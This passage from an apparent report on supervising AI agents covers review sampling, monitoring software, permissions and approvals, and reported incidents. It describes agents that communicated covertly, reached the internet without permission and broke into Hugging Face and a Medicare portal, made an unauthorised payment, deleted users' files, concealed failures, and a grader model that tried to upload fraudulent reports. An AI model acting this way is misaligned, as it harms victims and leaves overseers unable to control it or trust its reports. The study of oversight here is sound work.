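Single actions are also hard to judge out of context. Opening a list of claimants, copying it and sending an email may each be routine, but together they can be a leak. The reviewer will understand more if she reads whole tasks. If each task takes 100 actions, she can read about 11 of the day's 500 tasks, so she has a 98% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one task a day. After 20 working days she will have read 220 tasks. If they are all clean, the rule of thumb for rare violations gives an upper limit of about 1.4% for the fault rate, which could still mean seven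 faulty tasks a day.

### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, which is that people also get worse at judging the actions they do read. It goes roughly like this:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things, so someone has to supervise them while they work.
2. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user stops paying close attention to what she approves.
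3. The more work she hands over, the less she practises the skills she needs to judge it.
4. Developers may treat her approvals as evidence of success and train the next version on them. The agent then learns to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

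Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. The step about attention is the best supported, since it fits decades of research on vigilance. The evidence on skills is less direct, because much of it concerns people who use AI, for example to write essays, rather than people who check it. A reviewer who decides a claim before seeing the system's answer is practising the skill she needs, so the slogan fits independent reviewers less well than it fits users who click "approve" all day. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

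Developers could test part of the argument with records of how often users interrupt their agents. But fewer interruptions could also mean fewer mistakes, so developers would need to plant known errors early and late in a session.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. That difference is real, but organisations can adapt too, by having someone other than the user do the checking. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that no interface can give a tired person rest or supply a skill she lacks. The third is that well-trained agents will soon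 need no supervision. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents trained on people's preferences inherit those people's faults.

Many of their remedies resemble those for other reviewers, such as planting errors, rotating reviewers and keeping the checker separate from anyone who benefits from approval. A few are specific to agents. The office can deliberately delete a file and then ask an agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent reports that it can't. It can also compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log, and track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

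### Software, permissions and approvals

Software can read every action and pass a few to people, much as automated fairness monitors do with decisions. Suppose 20 of the 50,000 daily actions are harmful, and the software catches 18 of them but mistakenly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then have about 518 actions to examine. If each takes two minutes to understand in context, that is 17 hours of work, enough for three people. If the software mistakenly flags 5% instead, reviewers would have about 2,500 to examine, and the office would need 14 people to find the same 18 harmful actions.

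OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also uses AI models to choose conversations for closer inspection. The models look through past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT caused it. This can reveal faults that nobody listed beforehand, but it will miss harm that the user enjoys or doesn't notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some people gave good ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in touch with reality.

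The checking software can fail too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. An automated grader marked some of the agent's responses right and others wrong. In another case in October 2026, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

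Even a correct alarm may come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that a registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. The alert may not give a reason either, so the office must keep its own records for the reviewer to find out what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly recommends that developers and deployers keep information that investigators can request after an incident. For the address agent, that would include its instructions and permissions, every action it took and everything a person approved.

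**Limits on permissions** protect claimants even when nobody is reading. The office could have let the agent write to claimants but not to outside companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes permission to see data from permission to act, and this agent needed to read the old addresses but not to delete them. However, limits cover only the dangers somebody anticipated, and they fail if an agent can get round the barrier that enforces them, as the agent seeking the hospital data did after it was refused. Permitted actions can also add up to harm, for example if an agent that is allowed to send a claimant a reminder sends her forty.

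The office can require a person to approve any step it can't undo. If one action in 500 is irreversible, there are 100 a day, and a reviewer can give each one more than three minutes. If the office cautiously asks for approval of one action in 20, she has less than nine seconds for each of 2,500 requests, and approval becomes a formality. Deciding which steps are irreversible is difficult. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Reading a medical file changes nothing in the records, but nobody can undo the breach of privacy. The reviewer should also see the action, not just the agent's description of it, because Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures.

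### What people found in agents' records

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI didn't find out until September.

The six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. But an agent under test can reach real websites and spend real money. People therefore have to start reviewing an agent's actions as soon as the agent can affect anyone outside the laboratory, which may be long before release.

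The 19 cases don't give an error rate, because they include only what OpenAI found and disclosed. They also depend on how OpenAI searched. While investigating an incident in July, it improved its monitoring software's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour it had just seen. That makes sense, but such a search will tend to find more of those kinds of behaviour, much like a review limited to cases on a list of known risks.

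#### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident shows how an organisation can see a warning without understanding it. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating through a message board and reached the internet without permission while the company was training new models in May. One team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage on 5 July, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, and OpenAI resumed its internal cybersecurity tests.

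During those tests, agents set up a new board and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI connected that activity to the intrusion. The alert exposed the problem about seven weeks after a person had seen part of it. A shared record of unexplained behaviour might have brought the two teams together sooner.

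Anthropic also disclosed attempts by its AI to break out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both firms said staff initially did not notice.

#### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that also paid the Robodebt refunds, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

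| Date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia saw the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
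| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

(A report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July. The month is probably a slip, since 19 June in Australia was partly 18 June in the United States.)

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions" of test and training runs. The review caught something nobody had noticed at the time, a benefit that Mitchell and colleagues' emphasis on live supervision can obscure. But finding the breach took up to 54 days, and people then knew about it for another 29 days without telling its victim, a delay unrelated to the speed of machines.

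OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive" but the situation "fundamentally unacceptable", ABC News reports. The government also asked why its security agencies had failed to detect the breach. An organisation that relies on an AI developer to report such breaches depends on that developer's diligence.

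The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. The EU already requires developers of the general-purpose models it considers most risky to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). A deadline helps only after someone has found the incident, so it would have shortened the 29 days after discovery but not the 54 days before it.

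#### Incidents that outsiders noticed

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective made another case public. They found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a crude drift alarm would have gone off, had one been running. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

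Users can notice damage to their own property. In July 2026, several developers said that GPT-5.6, a model OpenAI had released, had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). This entry in the OECD's incident monitor is partly an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened. But it illustrates that complaints will reveal faults that are hard to overlook, such as a missing database, and may miss those that users never learn about, such as an agent copying their data.

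Outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to publish about incidents involving AI agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources, and METR believes most of these incidents occurred in real use. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. Readers can't tell from these counts whose agents are safest, because a company that looks harder and publishes more will appear to have more incidents.

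### Targets in the Iran war

Speed can also defeat review when a person has to approve each action. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If a proper check took two hours, the military would need 84 teams working at all times. These sums don't prove that the checks were careless, since the number of teams is an assumption and staff may have checked many targets before the war. But a building's use can change between an early check and the strike.

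On the first day of the war, two missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several causes in the evidence it reports.

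Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Without the official findings, outsiders can't tell whether the software suggested the school as a target, whether a person questioned it, or whether the same mistake would have happened without AI.

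The wider argument about such systems is also unsettled. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published the same day in November, analyzes early military AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased there as AI was introduced, but this does not establish that AI caused the increase.

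If the officials' account of Minab is right, giving reviewers more time with the same file might not have saved the school, because the old image would still have shown what the place used to be. The reviewer needed a recent image or a colleague who knew the town. Later review could explain how the school became a target and lead the military to recheck other targets chosen from equally old images, but it could not undo the strike. Software could block approval of any target whose newest image is older than a fixed limit. The military would then have to slow its strikes to allow time to obtain new images and have people examine them.
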